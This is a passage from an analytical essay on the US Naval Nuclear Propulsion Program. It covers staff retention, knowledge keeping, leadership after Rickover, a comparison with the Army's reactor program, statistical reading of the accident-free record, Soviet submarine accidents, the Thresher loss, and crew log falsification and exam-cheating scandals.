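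The employers competing for the program's people are short of staff too. The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* (2026) reports that government nuclear agencies and private power companies are both losing many specialists to retirement. A power company replacing a retiring reactor operator will naturally consider former Navy operators. The report covers the wider nuclear security workforce, including people who guard weapons and power stations, so it does not measure the program's own losses.

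The laboratories have nevertheless grown. NASA's team counted about 5,500 people at Bettis and Knolls in 2003, when the program had 103 reactors. Nearly 8,000 people now work there, although the number of reactors has fallen to 96. Design work on the Columbia-class plant, which began in fiscal year 2010, must account for some of the growth. The laboratories can clearly recruit, since their staff has grown by nearly half, but they will also have many newer people, whom longer-serving staff have to find time to teach.

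### Keeping what people know

Even with good retention, every expert eventually leaves. NASA's team described several ways in which the program tries to keep their knowledge.

The program's main written record is a set of technical specifications, which contain the top-level requirements for designing, building, operating and maintaining the reactors. Engineers revise them periodically to include lessons from ships and laboratories, and start the next plant's design from the revised version. A valve problem on one ship can therefore change the valves in later designs. By 2003 the specifications drew on more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation.

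Naval Reactors includes its safety criteria among its other technical requirements instead of in a separate document, so a pump designer finds the safety requirements for pumps alongside the other pump requirements. This fits the program's view that safety is every engineer's job. But a newcomer cannot read the safety rules from beginning to end, and probably needs an experienced colleague to explain how they fit together.

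The "Why?" documents record the reasons for specifications, which the specifications often omit. Suppose a specification requires a weld to cool slowly, and a shipyard asks to cool it faster to save a day. If the rule was written because an old alloy cracked, and the program no longer uses that alloy, the engineer can consider the request. If the current alloy cracks in the same way, the engineer must refuse. Without the record, the engineer would have to keep the rule forever or take a risk by dropping it. The program also kept its early paper files and later made historical records available electronically, so engineers can look up what their predecessors decided.

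Some knowledge is hard to write down. An experienced welder may notice that something looks wrong before he can explain it. For specialised work such as welding, brazing, heat treatment and software control, the program names particular experts as "process sponsors". These experts are usually very experienced, and they advise and mentor people at all the program's sites and contractors. A small supplier with a brazing problem can get help from someone who has seen it before. NASA's team suggested that NASA set up its own version.

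In 2003, one of the laboratories was also planning to record lectures and discussions by senior experts close to retirement. Recordings cost little and last indefinitely, but a viewer can't ask about a fault the speaker never mentioned. A process sponsor can answer such questions, but only until he retires, so the program still has to train his successor before then. Having two laboratories probably helps as well. One reviews the other's reactor designs, so people at both have to understand each design.

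The recent refuelling of two Los Angeles-class submarines, after a gap of nearly 15 years, tested these arrangements. Houston credits its success to expertise that spans generations under a "career-for-life model". An engineer who was 35 at the previous refuelling would have been about 50 at this one, so the program could probably call on people who had done the job before, as well as on their records. It cannot count on that every time, because the reactor cores in the new Columbia-class submarines are designed to last the life of the ship, so the program will get fewer chances to practise refuelling submarines.

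## Why did the program outlast its founder?

Rickover ran the program for 33 years, and many people could not imagine it without him. Beach wrote that Rickover got rid of any potential successor as soon as one appeared. Duncan, a government historian who worked in Rickover's office for years, reports that Rickover was unsure whether another leader could maintain his principles. His successors have now run the program for almost 45 years.

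Naval Reactors kept its powers and funding after its founder left, and as far as outsiders can tell, it also kept its way of working. Some of the usual explanations account for the program's survival much better than for the survival of its working habits, which it could have lost even with its powers and funding intact.

### How Rickover left

Rickover's position was never formally secure. In 1953 the Navy passed him over for promotion from captain, which would have forced him to retire. The Senate held up the Navy's list of new admirals until the Navy secretary ordered a special selection board, which promoted him. Congress stepped in again in January 1964, when regulations required him to retire. After that he needed a new appointment every two years, and he got one each time for 18 years.

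In November 1981 John Lehman, the 39-year-old Navy secretary, recommended that Rickover, who was 81, retire. Lehman called his reasons "actuarial", meaning Rickover's age. Days later, according to Time's *Newest Sub, Oldest Sailor*, Rickover attended the commissioning of the *Ohio*, the first submarine built for Trident missiles. President Reagan soon agreed to replace him, according to *Admiral retired* (1981) in New Zealand's The Press.

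Rickover may have left no chosen heir, but the program had a generation of officers who had come through his interviews, schools and headquarters. The Navy and the Department of Energy chose one of them, Admiral Kinnaird McKee, as the new director. McKee had served in eight diesel submarines before Rickover interviewed and accepted him. He was then second-in-command of the *Nautilus*, spent two years at Naval Reactors and commanded the submarine *Dace*. He promised the congressional armed services committees that he would not lower standards or change proven practices.

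He also inherited a long-serving staff, whose hundred most senior people had been with the program for 15 years on average. Of the 21 senior headquarters managers Duncan lists for 1982, twelve had joined in the 1950s and none after 1970. Nearly all the senior staff were still there two years after McKee made his promise.

Duncan took this as a sign that Rickover's principles had become part of the institution. It is fairly weak evidence, because the people who kept the principles were the ones Rickover had taught. Stronger evidence comes from 2003. Most of those people must have retired by then, yet NASA's team found the letters and direct reports much as Rickover had left them.

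### The order and the law

Executive Order 12344 came into force on 1 February 1982, the day McKee took over. Reagan's stated aim was to preserve "the basic structure, policies, and practices" that the program had developed (Reagan Library, 1982).

The order keeps the program in two departments and requires one person to head both halves. That person may be a civilian or a naval officer, active or retired, but must have technical training and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The president approves the appointment, which lasts eight years. The secretaries of energy and the Navy can shorten or extend it only if both agree, so a Navy secretary who dislikes the director cannot end the term early alone, as an angry superior might have done with Rickover.

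The director reports to the chief of naval operations, the Navy's most senior officer, and to an assistant secretary in the Department of Energy. The order also gives the director direct access to the secretary of the Navy and the secretary of energy, so neither superior could keep a disagreement about reactor safety from reaching them.

The director's authority covers a reactor's whole life, from research to disposal, and includes setting and enforcing the safety rules. The order also gives the director control of training, along with a say ("assistance and concurrence") in who supervises, operates or maintains a naval reactor. Without that clause, the Navy's personnel system could have gradually taken back control over choosing officers.

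The order leaves out much of what earlier directors did, including interviews, letters to the director, written dissents and six months of practice on a live reactor. A director could drop any of these without breaking the law. The order protects the director's power to maintain these practices, so the program depends heavily on choosing the right person, and the order adds no outside regulator to catch a bad choice.

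A later president could have cancelled the executive order, but in October 1984 Congress removed that risk with a provision keeping it in force "until changed by law" (U.S. Code, *2012 US Code*, 2012). In 1999, after security failures at the nuclear weapons laboratories, Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration to manage the weapons work. The program's director became one of the new agency's deputy administrators, but Congress left the order in force (U.S. Code, *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*). In December 2025, Congress moved the 1984 provision to the part of federal law that governs the armed forces and kept its wording (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025).

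Congress could have merged Naval Reactors into a larger organisation on any of these occasions. Rickover had died in 1986, and by 1999 few members of Congress can have felt a personal debt to him, so they were probably supporting the office itself.

### The directors since Rickover

| Director | Took over | Left | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinnaird McKee | February 1982 | October 1988 | 6 years 8 months |
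| Bruce DeMars | October 1988 | September 1996 | 7 years 11 months |
| Frank Bowman | September 1996 | November 2004 | 8 years 1 month |
| Kirkland Donald | November 2004 | November 2012 | 8 years |
| John Richardson | November 2012 | August 2015 | 2 years 9 months |
| James Caldwell | August 2015 | January 2024 | 8 years 5 months |
| William Houston | January 2024 | in office | nearly 3 years |

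The six of Rickover's successors who have left served about seven years on average, while most senior officers change jobs every two or three. Directors' eight-year terms are longer than a presidential term, so they will normally serve under more than one set of political superiors.

Richardson left early because President Obama chose him as chief of naval operations. The move gave the Navy a leader who understood its reactors, and there is no public sign that it harmed the program. But a long final post is valuable partly because the holder isn't seeking another promotion. A director who might be promoted has a reason to avoid annoying the people who decide promotions, for example by insisting that a ship stay in port. The law does not prevent directors from leaving early for better jobs, and if several in a row did so, the eight-year term would do much less to protect their independence.

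Caldwell stayed past his eight years, probably because one Republican senator had held up senior military appointments to protest the Pentagon's abortion policy. The Senate approved the last eleven four-star nominees only in December 2023 (Shane, 2023, *Senate OKs 11 four-star nominees, ending ongoing nomination fight*), and Houston took over three weeks later.

Every director so far has been an admiral from the submarine force, although the order allows a civilian. Houston, who became an officer in 1990, is almost certainly the first who did not interview with Rickover as a young man and was instead chosen from the start by Rickover's successors. Rickover's judgement of people therefore shaped the program's leadership for about four decades after he left.

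### What institutional constancy requires

The program seems to have achieved what political scientists call institutional constancy, which means that an organisation faithfully keeps its commitments over many generations of staff. Todd La Porte, who had helped study carrier flight decks, developed the idea with Ann Keller for hazards such as nuclear waste, which will be dangerous long after the people who made it have died. In *Assuring institutional constancy*, La Porte and Keller (1996) observed that the public increasingly demands such constancy from agencies that run hazardous systems, and they proposed a way to analyse it.

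Some of their conditions concern an organisation's will to keep a promise. It needs a formal commitment to the original goal, leaders who keep restating it, norms that new staff absorb from old ones, and outside regulators and public groups who will complain if it strays from the goal. The others concern its ability to keep the promise. It must have the skills to do the work and reward people who look after the long term. It must also have the resources to pass knowledge from one generation to the next, study the future effects of its current work, and notice early signs of failure in time to correct them.

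An agency needs both expertise and lasting political commitment. A waste store with excellent engineers would fail if a new government dropped the commitment, and a sincere commitment would achieve little if nobody at the store could still read the instruments.

Crawford and Krahn (1998) argue in *The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* that Naval Reactors meets both kinds of condition. They credit public trust in the program to its written goals, personal accountability, stable norms, openness and outside scrutiny. They credit its ability to do the work to technical excellence, a unified organisation with protected authority, firm control of contractors, and above all the way it chooses, develops and keeps its people. They also stress that it is responsible for its reactors from design to disposal. This gives it a reason to consider disposal when choosing materials. Their evidence that the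 practices belong to the institution, and not just to Rickover, includes the program's response to the loss of the submarine *Thresher* in 1963 and its continuity after he retired.

Both men were former staff who admired the program. Crawford left in 1963. Krahn was on the headquarters staff from 1978 to 1983, so he saw Rickover replaced but only about a year of what followed. They therefore relied largely on what they could learn from outside about the continuity that matters most to their argument.

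Their method is a bigger weakness than their loyalty, because they listed the virtues of an organisation that had lasted without checking whether organisations that collapsed had shared them. Openness is also a strange virtue to claim for the program, since its designs are secret and its own staff do most of the reviewing. The program fits La Porte and Keller's conditions on ability very well but their condition on outside pressure much less well. The weaker fit suggests either that the condition is not essential or that the program has not yet needed it.

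### Steady orders and friends in Congress

Other explanations rely less on the program's own habits. The simplest is that the Navy has always needed its reactors. According to Duncan's lists, the Navy had commissioned nearly 150 nuclear ships, built by seven shipyards, by June 1985. Yang claims in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* that the Navy has built at least one reactor every year since the 1950s.

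Demand for new ships has been uneven. Five of the seven yards had finished their last nuclear ship by 1973, and the Navy ordered very few submarines in the 1990s. But a nuclear ship takes years to build and runs for decades, so the program always had ships to finish, refuel or repair between orders, which kept most of its engineers and operators in practice.

The program nearly lost a major project in 1953, when the Eisenhower administration abruptly cancelled the requirement for an aircraft carrier reactor, according to the Naval Submarine League. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission who strongly supported the Navy, worked with Rickover to salvage part of the work. That July the commission assigned Rickover to build a civilian power station, which became the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania. Shippingport was the world's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station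 and reached its planned 60 megawatts in December 1957.

Political support kept the program busy when military demand failed. Duncan describes this support as a shield that spared engineers much of the bureaucracy that slows other government projects. Besides saving Rickover's career, Congress protected the office itself. When it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, it required, in the laws creating the successor agencies, that the naval program stay under civilian control. This preserved the structure that gave Rickover two sources of authority. But Schratz (1983), in *Admiral Rickover and the Cult of Personality*, accused him of playing the two agencies against each other to advance his career.

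Congress also sometimes created demand for nuclear ships. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, doubted that nuclear power was worth the extra cost in surface ships. Hodgson traces the dispute from McNamara's time onwards and gives Congress a critical part in it. The Navy ended up with nine nuclear cruisers but retired the last of them in 1999. Congress got ships built that the Pentagon did not want, but it could not make the Navy go on wanting them. Nuclear submarines and carriers have lasted because the Navy itself thinks nuclear power is worth paying for in those ships.

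Demand and political support explain very well why Naval Reactors still exists, but much less about why it stayed strict. If anything, a Navy that badly wants ships at sea gives engineers a reason to accept a doubtful weld.

### One reactor type, long contracts, secrecy and fear

Keeping to pressurised water helped the engineers as well as the trainees. One submarine plant, the S5W, went into nearly a hundred submarines, so a lesson from one could help the others. Some critics complained that Naval Reactors had settled too early and blocked smaller, lighter and cheaper reactors. Duncan replies that its engineers studied gas-cooled, liquid-metal-cooled and organic-liquid designs and found each unsuitable for warships. He adds that other navies and most of the world's nuclear power stations chose pressurised water too. The choice probably helped the program last, but many power companies used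 the same type of reactor with much less success.

The program's long relationships with its contractors also helped it keep specialised skills. These relationships began partly because Argonne, the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratory near Chicago, worked on the first submarine reactor but would not accept technical direction from Rickover's office. He gradually moved the work to Westinghouse at Bettis. Westinghouse and General Electric then ran the two main laboratories for more than forty years each. The program survived the departure of both companies, so its continuity seems to depend less on the contracts than on the laboratories' staff and the headquarters engineers who direct them.

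Secrecy may have protected the program from critics and competitors, but it can only hide a bad organisation for a while, not make it good. The nuclear weapons plants were at least as secret, and Congress still set up a safety board to oversee them. The board found weaknesses such as the unreviewed procedures at Pantex.

Fear may explain the program's habits better. In Beach's account, Rickover understood early that even a small accident, of a kind common in other industries, would give his enemies an excuse to get rid of him and badly delay nuclear ships. An organisation that believes one mistake could end it has a strong reason to look for small faults. That belief can outlive the person who first held it, because each generation can teach it to the next.

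Rickover may have exaggerated the danger to the program, however. The United States kept building nuclear submarines after the *Thresher* sank. The Soviet Navy kept building them for decades after a reactor accident on the submarine *K-19* in July 1961 killed eight of the crew within weeks. A country that thinks it needs these ships will probably tolerate more than Rickover feared. But fear can keep people careful even if they exaggerate the danger, and nobody can tell how Congress would react to a reactor accident on an American ship until one happens.

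### The Army's reactors

Unlike the Navy's program, the Army Nuclear Power Program did not last. It began in 1954 and ended in 1978, after building and operating nine reactors for the Army, Navy and Air Force (Deaton, 2024, *Decommissioning the Army's Former Nuclear Power Plant in Alaska*). It aimed to supply power and heat to remote bases, where fuel was hard to deliver.

The Army nuclear program's plants were small and scattered. Atomic Insights' *Army Nuclear Power Plants* lists a 1,250-kilowatt plant that powered an Air Force radar station in Wyoming and a 1,750-kilowatt plant that the Navy owned in Antarctica. The largest, at 10,000 kilowatts, was on the *Sturgis*, a converted cargo ship that supplied electricity and fresh water in the Panama Canal Zone from 1968 to 1975.

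The Army's training was rather like Rickover's. The U.S. Army's *Pioneer in military use of nuclear power provides insight on facility* describes a school at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, that took students from all three services. They learned the basics of nuclear power at universities, then practised on the fort's own working reactor. There is little good evidence on how well the school trained them. But it shows that a program can train its own operators, combining theory with practice on a live reactor, and still close.

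The Army program also had the fatal accident that Rickover dreaded. SL-1 was a small boiling water reactor at the Idaho testing station where Rickover had his first prototype. On the night of 3 January 1961, two soldiers and a Navy electrician were preparing to restart it after a holiday shutdown. They had to reconnect the control rods to the machinery that moved them, which meant lifting the central rod about four inches by hand. One of the men pulled it up about 20 inches. The reactor's power surged within a fraction of a second, the water flashed to steam, and the explosion killed all three. Investigators never established why he lifted it so far.

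Withdrawing one control rod should not have been enough to start the SL-1 reactor. The naval rule that a core must shut down safely even with one rod stuck out would have forbidden its design. Duncan blames the accident on a failure to put engineering first and to hold somebody totally responsible. Argonne had designed the reactor, a contractor ran it for the Atomic Energy Commission, and military crews worked the shifts. That does look like the divided responsibility Rickover complained about, though Duncan was writing an official history of Rickover's work and was inclined to see it that way.

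The SL-1 accident did not close the Army program at once. The Wyoming and Antarctic plants and the *Sturgis* all started after it. Atomic Insights' *Letter from the Editor* notes that new projects nearly stopped in 1962 and 1963, and suggests money as a cause, because the Army was spending more on Vietnam and cutting research unrelated to weapons. It also speculates, without offering evidence, that Rickover might have used the accident against a rival for funds. According to an online encyclopedia article, *Army Nuclear Power Program*, the Atomic Energy Commission began to withdraw its support in 1966, as the war reduced military funding for long-term research. The accident happened two years before the new projects stopped and could have contributed to the program's decline, but the sources do not establish how much.

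The Army could manage without its reactors more easily than the Navy could. A remote base could burn diesel, which cost about 25 cents a gallon in American towns at the time, though far more by the time it reached the Antarctic. Diesel could not take a submarine across an ocean underwater. This difference is evidence that demand was the main reason the naval program survived, and it suggests that demand also helps sustain expertise. With only nine reactors of several types, the Army had few jobs to offer an experienced operator and few chances to apply lessons from one plant to another.

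The comparison supports training much less as an explanation for survival, since both programs trained their own people. It also counts against the idea that one accident ends a program, because the Army program lasted 17 years after the SL-1 accident. SL-1 is consistent with the view that Rickover's standards made his reactors safer, since the two programs worked under the same commission at the same time and only the Army's had a core that could start when a single rod was withdrawn.

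But the programs differed in almost every way. The Navy had a determined leader who stayed for 33 years, two dedicated laboratories, strong support in Congress, and far more reactors. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences. They also can't show what would have happened if the Army had badly needed its reactors but trained its crews poorly, or if the Navy had suddenly stopped ordering submarines in 1965. The weapons plants come closest to the first scenario. They had steady demand, money and secrecy, and they survived with lower standards than the naval program. So demand seems close to necessary for an organisation like this to last, but it can sustain a mediocre organisation as well as a good one.

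The causes may also reinforce each other. Navy leaders kept ordering nuclear ships partly because the early ones were reliable, and the ships were reliable partly because Rickover had the money and authority to insist on reliability. He won that authority from Congress by delivering the *Nautilus*. It is therefore unclear whether the demand for nuclear ships or the program's standards would have lasted without the other.

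The Army lost its reactor expertise long ago, apart from the engineers now dismantling its last plants. The military wants small reactors on land again. In *Navy installing advanced nuclear microreactor at Indiana command*, Ceder (2026) reported in September that the Navy is installing one at Crane, Indiana, to make electricity independently of the civilian grid. Almost everyone who learned to run a reactor at Fort Belvoir must have retired by now, so the new plants will need operators from somewhere else. The naval program is an obvious place to look because it never stopped training them.

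## How good is the record, and where has the culture failed?

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's central claim is that it has never had a reactor accident. It also says in its handbook that it has never released radioactivity that harmed human health or the environment. Houston (2026), in *Access anywhere, anytime*, called the safety record "unmatched". Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, was slightly more careful, calling it "near flawless" in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program 75th Anniversary* (2024).

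The handbook does not define "reactor accident". Engineers usually use the term for fuel damage or an uncontrolled chain reaction, so a smaller fault would not count. In 1973, for example, reactor coolant leaked aboard the submarine *Guardfish* in the Pacific, and several crew members went to hospital for monitoring. The claim also does not cover the rest of the ship. The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines with everyone aboard, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, and it attributes neither loss to a reactor accident.

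### Radiation doses and releases

The program publishes more about radiation than about anything else that could go wrong. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) gives doses in rem, a unit of radiation exposure. In 2025 the average monitored shipyard worker received 0.009 rem and the average monitored person in the fleet 0.006. The federal limit for workers is 5 rem a year, and Americans receive roughly 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. The program's total dose that year was about 2% of its 1966 peak, although it now has more ships, and nobody has received over 2 rem in a year since 1979.

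The program adopted the 5-rem limit in 1967, 27 years before it became the federal limit. Mueller and colleagues report no breach from 1969 onwards, which suggests someone exceeded it in 1967 or 1968. That would not have broken the federal rule at the time, which allowed 3 rem every three months.

The program also reports that its ships and bases have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of any shore since 1971. That is less than the natural radioactivity in the harbour water that one submarine displaces. The figure covers only gamma radioactivity, so it leaves out tritium and carbon-14, which emit beta radiation. Mueller and colleagues put the tritium at under 200 curies a year, nearly all of it released far out at sea. Tritium is much less hazardous per curie, and a single commercial power station releases more, so the omission doesn't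 conceal a danger.

### Who checks the figures

The Navy takes most of these measurements itself. A Department of Energy laboratory checks samples from each harbour at least once a year, but the program belongs to the department as well as the Navy. The Environmental Protection Agency's own harbour surveys agreed with the Navy's results, though Mueller and colleagues say the agency did them "previously". Japan measures radiation in the ports that American nuclear ships visit.

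Two outside reviews of the program's radiation dose records were favourable, but both are more than 30 years old. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) examined Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine and concluded in 1983 that its dose records were accurate and that unreported accidents were very unlikely. In 1991 Congress's auditors found that the program's laboratories recorded exposures accurately and that these exposures were generally lower than at commercial nuclear plants.

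NIOSH went to Portsmouth because two researchers, Thomas Najarian and Theodore Colton, had reported with the *Boston Globe* that radiation workers there were dying of leukaemia at five times the expected rate. NIOSH found errors in their work and no such excess. Later studies were mostly reassuring too. The largest, published by Johns Hopkins University in 2024, covered 437,937 shipyard workers and found lower cancer death rates among radiation workers than among their colleagues. Cancers of the airways were an exception, which smoking and asbestos could explain.

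The results are slightly less favourable than the program's summary suggests. Mueller and colleagues conclude that all but one of the studies of Navy and shipyard personnel found no link between dose and cancer deaths. The exception is a 2005 NIOSH study, which estimated that an average lifetime shipyard dose raised the risk of dying of leukaemia from 0.33% to 0.36%. But their review also describes a 2015 study that pooled Portsmouth workers with staff from four Department of Energy sites and found a small, statistically significant increase in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Both estimates rest on few deaths and, if correct, imply a very small effect.

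The program and the Department of Veterans Affairs openly disagree about compensation for radiation injury. In 2025 veterans filed 1,640 claims with the department for radiation injury connected with the program, and the department awarded 128. The program's own table lists only 73 awards in the program's whole history, because it has left out new claims from veterans since 2023. The Navy considers every award unjustified, and it has a good scientific case, since 89% of the 2025 claims involved lifetime doses below 1 rem. Even so, the program should not leave the number of people who have won compensation to a footnote.

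Outsiders know least about near misses. The program does not publish a regular count of its incidents. Mueller and colleagues explain that it has repeatedly widened its definition of a radiological incident to include smaller faults, so that people keep reporting them. This is a sensible way to run a reporting system, but it means that even published totals would not show whether the program is improving.

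Secrecy could in principle hide something worse. A 1996 catalogue of nuclear ship accidents by NKS, a Nordic nuclear safety research body, lists "US Navy Reactor Accident?" for 1954, before any nuclear ship had gone to sea. But a fatal or polluting accident would be very hard to conceal for long, because the program has trained over 150,000 people, most of whom have left and can talk to each other. It would be much easier to hide a fuel element failure at sea that the crew dealt with quietly.

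### What zero accidents can show

If accidents happen at random at a constant rate *r* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in *N* reactor-years is:

P(no accidents) = e^(−*rN*)

The program has run for about 7,700 reactor-years without an accident. The 95% upper bound on its accident rate, meaning the highest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of no accidents in that time, is 3.0 ÷ 7,700, or about 3.9 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. With 96 reactors, that rate would mean an average of one accident every 27 years. The true rate may well be far lower, but the accident-free record alone cannot rule out any rate below the upper bound.

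For comparison, *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, lists three significant accidents at civilian power stations in over 20,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Five cores melted in all, three of them at Fukushima. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from the anti-nuclear group WISE International, quotes the physicist M.V. Ramana giving the same five, so the industry and its critics agree on that number. Sources differ more on what counts as an accident. The trade body also mentions a partial core melt in 1989 at Greifswald in East Germany, and Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten events that damaged a core, with Fukushima as one of them.

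| Civilian accidents counted | Reactor-years | Rate per 10,000 | Expected in 7,700 naval reactor-years | Chance the Navy would have had none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 significant accidents | 20,000 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 32% |
| 5 melted cores | 20,000 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 15% |
| 5 melted cores and Greifswald | 20,000 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 10 core-damage events | 19,000 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2% |

So if naval reactors were as likely to melt as civilian ones, the Navy would still have had about a 15% chance of a perfect record. A fairer calculation also allows for luck in the civilian figure. If the two groups had the same risk, each accident would have had a 72% chance of falling on the civilian side, which has 20,000 of the 27,700 reactor-years. The chance of all five doing so is 0.72 to the fifth power, or about 20%. Only the widest definition of an accident gives good statistical evidence that the Navy is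 safer. Secrecy also matters most under that definition, because outsiders would be least likely to hear of minor core damage on a warship.

Pooling all the civilian reactors ignores large differences between them. Chernobyl's reactor used graphite to slow its neutrons, and Fukushima's were boiling water reactors. Of the accidents in the first three rows, only Three Mile Island and Greifswald involved pressurised water reactors like the Navy's. If that type accounts for about 12,000 of the civilian reactor-years, two accidents imply a rate at which the Navy would have a 28% chance of having none. The three Fukushima meltdowns were also not independent, because one tsunami caused them all.

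A naval reactor-year also involves less running than a civilian one. The program's total rose from about 5,400 reactor-years in 2003 to 7,600 at the end of 2024, or roughly 100 a year for a fleet of about 100 reactors, so it must include time in port and dry dock, often with the reactor shut down. Civilian stations run near full power for most of the year. The difference makes the naval record look somewhat better than it should, though shut-down reactors still carry some risk, as the SL-1 accident showed.

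The Navy would need about 12,000 accident-free reactor-years to show with 95% confidence that its accident rate is below the five-core civilian rate. At its present size, the program would reach that total in about 45 years. Judging its safety sooner requires looking at how the reactors and the organisation work.

### How much is the reactor and how much the crew?

Naval reactors are easier to keep safe than large civilian ones, partly because they are small. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because its radioactive products are still decaying, and an hour later the heat is a little over 1% of full power. That is about 40 megawatts for a large civilian reactor, which produces over 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, and about 1 megawatt for the reactors in one class of Soviet submarine, which produced 70 megawatts each. The Fukushima cores melted because, about an hour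 after shutdown, the operators lost the means of removing this heat. If American submarine reactors are anywhere near the Soviet size, their crews have much less heat to remove and an ocean of cold water around them.

The two lost submarines show how tough the fuel is, even without a crew to look after it. Navy teams sampled water, sediment and marine life near the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion* several times up to 1998, when the reactors had been on the seabed for about thirty years or more. Mueller and colleagues report no sign that radioactivity had escaped from the fuel of either submarine. The sediment did contain cobalt-60 from the coolant systems, but the highest concentration measured in 1998 was less than a tenth of the sediment's natural radioactivity.

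The Soviet Navy is the best evidence that pressurised water and small size are not enough to prevent accidents. The National Interest's *Chernobyl At Sea* lists ten Soviet submarines that had nuclear accidents, plus an eleventh, *K-11*, that had an uncontrolled chain reaction during refuelling. Other lists include *K-11* among the ten. If the Soviet and American fleets had run for the same number of reactor-years at the same risk, the chance of all ten accidents being Soviet would be about one in a thousand, the same as a coin landing heads ten times in a row. Even if the Soviet ships had run twice as long, the chance would be only about 2%.

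Some of these accidents have little bearing on American ships. The 1968 accident on *K-27* killed nine people and injured 83, according to Johnston's Archive's *Database of radiological incidents and related events*. But the submarine's reactor was cooled by liquid metal (Hosseini, Amundsen and colleagues, 2015, *Inventory and source term evaluation of the dumped nuclear submarine K-27*), and the US Navy had given up on that type a decade earlier.

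*K-19* and *K-431* are closer comparisons. On 4 July 1961, *K-19*'s reactor cooling system sprang a leak and lost pressure in the North Atlantic. The submarine had no working backup to supply water to the core, so sailors went into the reactor compartment to weld one together, and eight of them died of radiation sickness. Johnston's *K-431 submarine reactor accident, 1985* describes an explosion on 10 August 1985, while workers were refuelling *K-431*, which had two pressurised water reactors, near Vladivostok. They had lifted the reactor's lid, and the control rods came up with it. The explosion killed ten men, and 49 of the people who cleaned up afterwards showed symptoms of radiation sickness.

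The accident on *K-19* was partly a failure of design, and the one on *K-431* was a failure by a shipyard. Of the ten accidents usually counted, four happened during operations at sea and the rest during construction, refuelling, repair, modification or shutdown. This suggests that much of the American advantage comes from controlling the shipyards as tightly as the crews, which supports giving one organisation charge of a reactor for its whole life. The comparison can't show how much the schools contribute, because the Soviet and American navies differed in their designs and shipyards as well as their training.

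The Soviet accidents are also a warning about secrecy. According to the environmental group Bellona (2003), the commander of the Russian navy still admitted to only one of them in 2003, the accident on *K-19*, which had already been the subject of a Hollywood film.

### The *Thresher*

The *Thresher* sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep dive off New England, after nine months in Portsmouth Naval Shipyard. All 129 people aboard died. The Navy's court of inquiry thought that a pipe carrying seawater had probably burst in the engine room, and that spray had shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew then tried to rise by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. Later tests on a sister ship showed that moisture in the compressed air could freeze and block its flow.

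Before the ship left the yard, workers checked 145 of its brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14% below standard. The yard did not check the rest. Rickover did not control most of these pipes because they lay outside the reactor plant. He told Congress that the loss reflected how the Navy designed, built and inspected its ships.

Rickover's own procedures mattered too. When a reactor shut down unexpectedly, the operators had to close the valves that let steam out to the turbines, because drawing steam tends to raise a reactor's power. This protected the reactor, but it left a submarine near its maximum depth with almost no propulsion for the several minutes the crew needed to restart. After the sinking, Rickover's engineers developed a faster restart and let crews keep using steam from the hot plant for a short time in an emergency.

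Bruce Rule, a former Navy acoustics analyst, later argued from underwater recordings that there had been no major flooding before the hull collapsed, and that an electrical failure had stopped the reactor's coolant pumps. If he is right, the reactor shut down before any major flooding, and the old procedure did even more harm. On either account, the program had given the reactor's safety too much weight relative to the ship's, and no letter, audit or dissent had corrected this before 129 people died.

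The Navy responded to the flooding with SUBSAFE, a separate certification scheme for the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it surface. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under the scheme.

Submarine crews have had other serious accidents with their reactors working normally. In January 2005 the *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed south of Guam, killing one sailor and injuring nearly a hundred. Investigators found that the crew had not checked other charts that marked a hazard there. In October 2021 the *Connecticut* hit an uncharted seamount, and the Navy removed the submarine's three most senior leaders after concluding that better planning and navigation would have prevented the accident. Both captains had come through the program's interviews, schools and examinations, but the habits these teach for running a reactor evidently don't always carry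 over to navigation.

### Falsified logs and shared answers

A nuclear crew tests the chemistry of its reactor's water every day, because the wrong chemistry makes metal corrode and the corrosion products become radioactive. In September 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped these tests for more than a month and invented the results. Investigators found no damage to the reactor. The Navy disciplined at least six of the crew and removed the captain.

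The program's own checks caught the false entries, but only in an examination near the end of the ship's deployment. Supervisors aboard should have reviewed the logs, and either they did not look closely or they knew the entries were false. Skipping one day's sample is tempting because it does almost no harm, and a false number in a log looks exactly like a true one until somebody compares it with other evidence.

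In 2010 the Navy removed the captain of the submarine *Memphis* and disciplined about a tenth of the crew after an investigation into cheating on qualification exams. Sailors had received answers by email before tests and had taken some tests without supervision. The Navy treated the cheating as one crew's failure, but several former officers told the Associated Press that it was more common.

The next case was much larger and occurred in the school system. In February 2014 a sailor at the Charleston prototype site reported that a colleague had offered him the answers to a written exam for engineering watch supervisor, the senior enlisted post in a reactor plant. The Navy announced the case within days, and Admiral John Richardson, then the director, spoke about it publicly. Investigators eventually implicated at least 78 enlisted sailors and found that the cheating had gone on for at least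 seven years. By August the Navy was expelling at least 34 of them, instructors and operators who were supposed to be teaching the standards.

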